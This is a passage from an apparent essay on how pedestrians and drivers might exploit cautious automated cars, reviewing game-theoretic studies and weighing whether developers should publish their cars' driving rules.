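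The result also depends on how much worse a collision is than a short wait. If someone considers a collision a million times worse, the chance of the car failing to stop must be below one in a million for stepping out to make sense. Nobody can learn that the risk is that low from watching a few hundred cars, and Waymo's cars have driven past school buses they should have stopped for. So Millard-Ball's prediction probably holds only if people treat the risk as negligible without calculating it, as many already do when they cross a road.

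#### A correct prediction that changes the traffic

When road users know how an automated car will drive, they act differently, which changes the situation the car faces. This didn't happen in most of the earlier cases, such as the delivery robot, which meets the same mud whether or not anyone understands it. Someone who has watched an automated car on quiet streets might correctly conclude that it always yields, and expect it to cross the city centre in ten minutes. But if everyone there also knows that it yields, people keep stepping out in front of it and the car hardly moves.

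The pedestrians' prediction remains correct, because the car yields each time. The passenger was right about the car's objective but wrong about the journey, because the passenger didn't account for how other people would respond to that objective. The developer may then give more weight to delay, which would make the pedestrians' knowledge of the objective out of date.

In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) also modelled a pedestrian and an automated car as players in a game. They suggest that cities may need new traffic rules to deal with the problem.

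#### Do people actually exploit cautious cars?

Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that he wanted to step in front of an automated car but always saw them a bit too late.

Some of the evidence from drivers supports him. In Broaddus and colleagues' study, drivers usually went ahead of a car that always yielded. In Alhuraish and colleagues' recordings, drivers typically cut in closer to Waymos than to human drivers. But neither result shows that people behaved this way because they knew the car's priorities. Drivers in the first study could have gone because they saw the other car slow down, and those in the second may have needed less room because they were pulling away faster.

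The evidence from pedestrians gives Millard-Ball's argument less support. People tended to be wary of automated cars in the Leeds experiment and the Chinese survey. Most of those who walked in front of the hidden-driver car at Stanford had the right of way, so they were hardly exploiting it. But most people in these studies probably had little experience of automated cars, and their caution may wear off. Millard-Ball's argument concerns people who have learned that the cars are safe.

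San Francisco has had robotaxis long enough to be a better test, but the evidence from there is also unclear. Waymo's complaint about overly passive cars fits the idea that always yielding has drawbacks, but its example involved a delivery truck, not pedestrians. The cars are now more assertive, so residents have less reason to believe that they always give way. To test Millard-Ball's prediction, researchers could count how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human drivers at the same crossings, and see whether the difference grows as residents gain experience with robotaxis.

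#### Cars that don't always yield

A car can discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of it if it sometimes keeps going. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested this idea with a real automated car and human participants. In their model, Sequential Chicken, the car accepts either a very small risk of a collision or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close to the pedestrian.

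With the payoffs above, for waiting to be the better choice, the car would have to keep going slightly more than once in every 1,000 times a pedestrian stepped out. It would then hit about one in 1,000 of the people who stepped out anyway, and it is hard to imagine a company publishing that policy. Passing uncomfortably close would be much less dangerous, but if the pedestrian's payoff for this was −5, the car would have to do it more than one time in five.

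Soni and Fox found that their model fitted participants' behaviour well if it gave a collision a fairly small penalty compared with lost time. They suggest that people were also trying to protect their personal space. Participants may also have known that the experimenters wouldn't let the car hurt them, in which case people on a real street would take the threat of a collision more seriously.

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) looks at a similar problem with drivers. Two cars arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and the closer one has the right of way. A human driver can still force a cautious automated car to back off by driving onto the bridge. The paper proposes that the automated car punish drivers who do this. Participants in an online test met the car 20 times, so they could learn that bullying it had consequences. In a city, a driver may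 never meet the same car again, so punishment would deter them only if they expected the whole fleet to behave the same way.

### Who can use the information

In a public comment on NHTSA's lamp proposal, Maxim Vovenko warned that drivers who expect an automated car to avoid collisions may cut in front of it or brake sharply to provoke it. A company that kept its cars' rules secret to prevent this would gain only limited protection, since people can learn that a car is cautious by watching it. It would also withhold the information from people who would use it well, such as a wheelchair user who wants to know how long the car will wait.

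The case for publishing limits is strongest when someone has time to check them. Suppose a car was following 15 metres behind another at 50 km/h and then collided with it. If the developer had published the first set of values in the RSS example, an investigator could show that the car had been 8 metres too close. If the values were secret, the developer could say afterwards that the car was designed to brake at 6 m/s², which would make the minimum distance 14 metres, and that the car had therefore been far enough back.

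A pedestrian can't make that calculation at the kerb. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in two seconds, and in Sukkerd and colleagues' study, even people with exact weights and a calculator often misjudged which route was best. A published limit could also give pedestrians false confidence. Someone who reads that a car "will not cause an accident" may think it can't hit them, but a car can follow every RSS rule and still hit a person who steps out too late.

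Residents could make better use of a plain description of how the car's behaviour has changed. Before Waymo's cars became more assertive, the company could have told people that the cars would start moving as soon as a pedestrian had cleared their path. A person can remember this and apply it at any crossing without knowing the weights. It would also have warned people about a manoeuvre their experience had given them no reason to expect.
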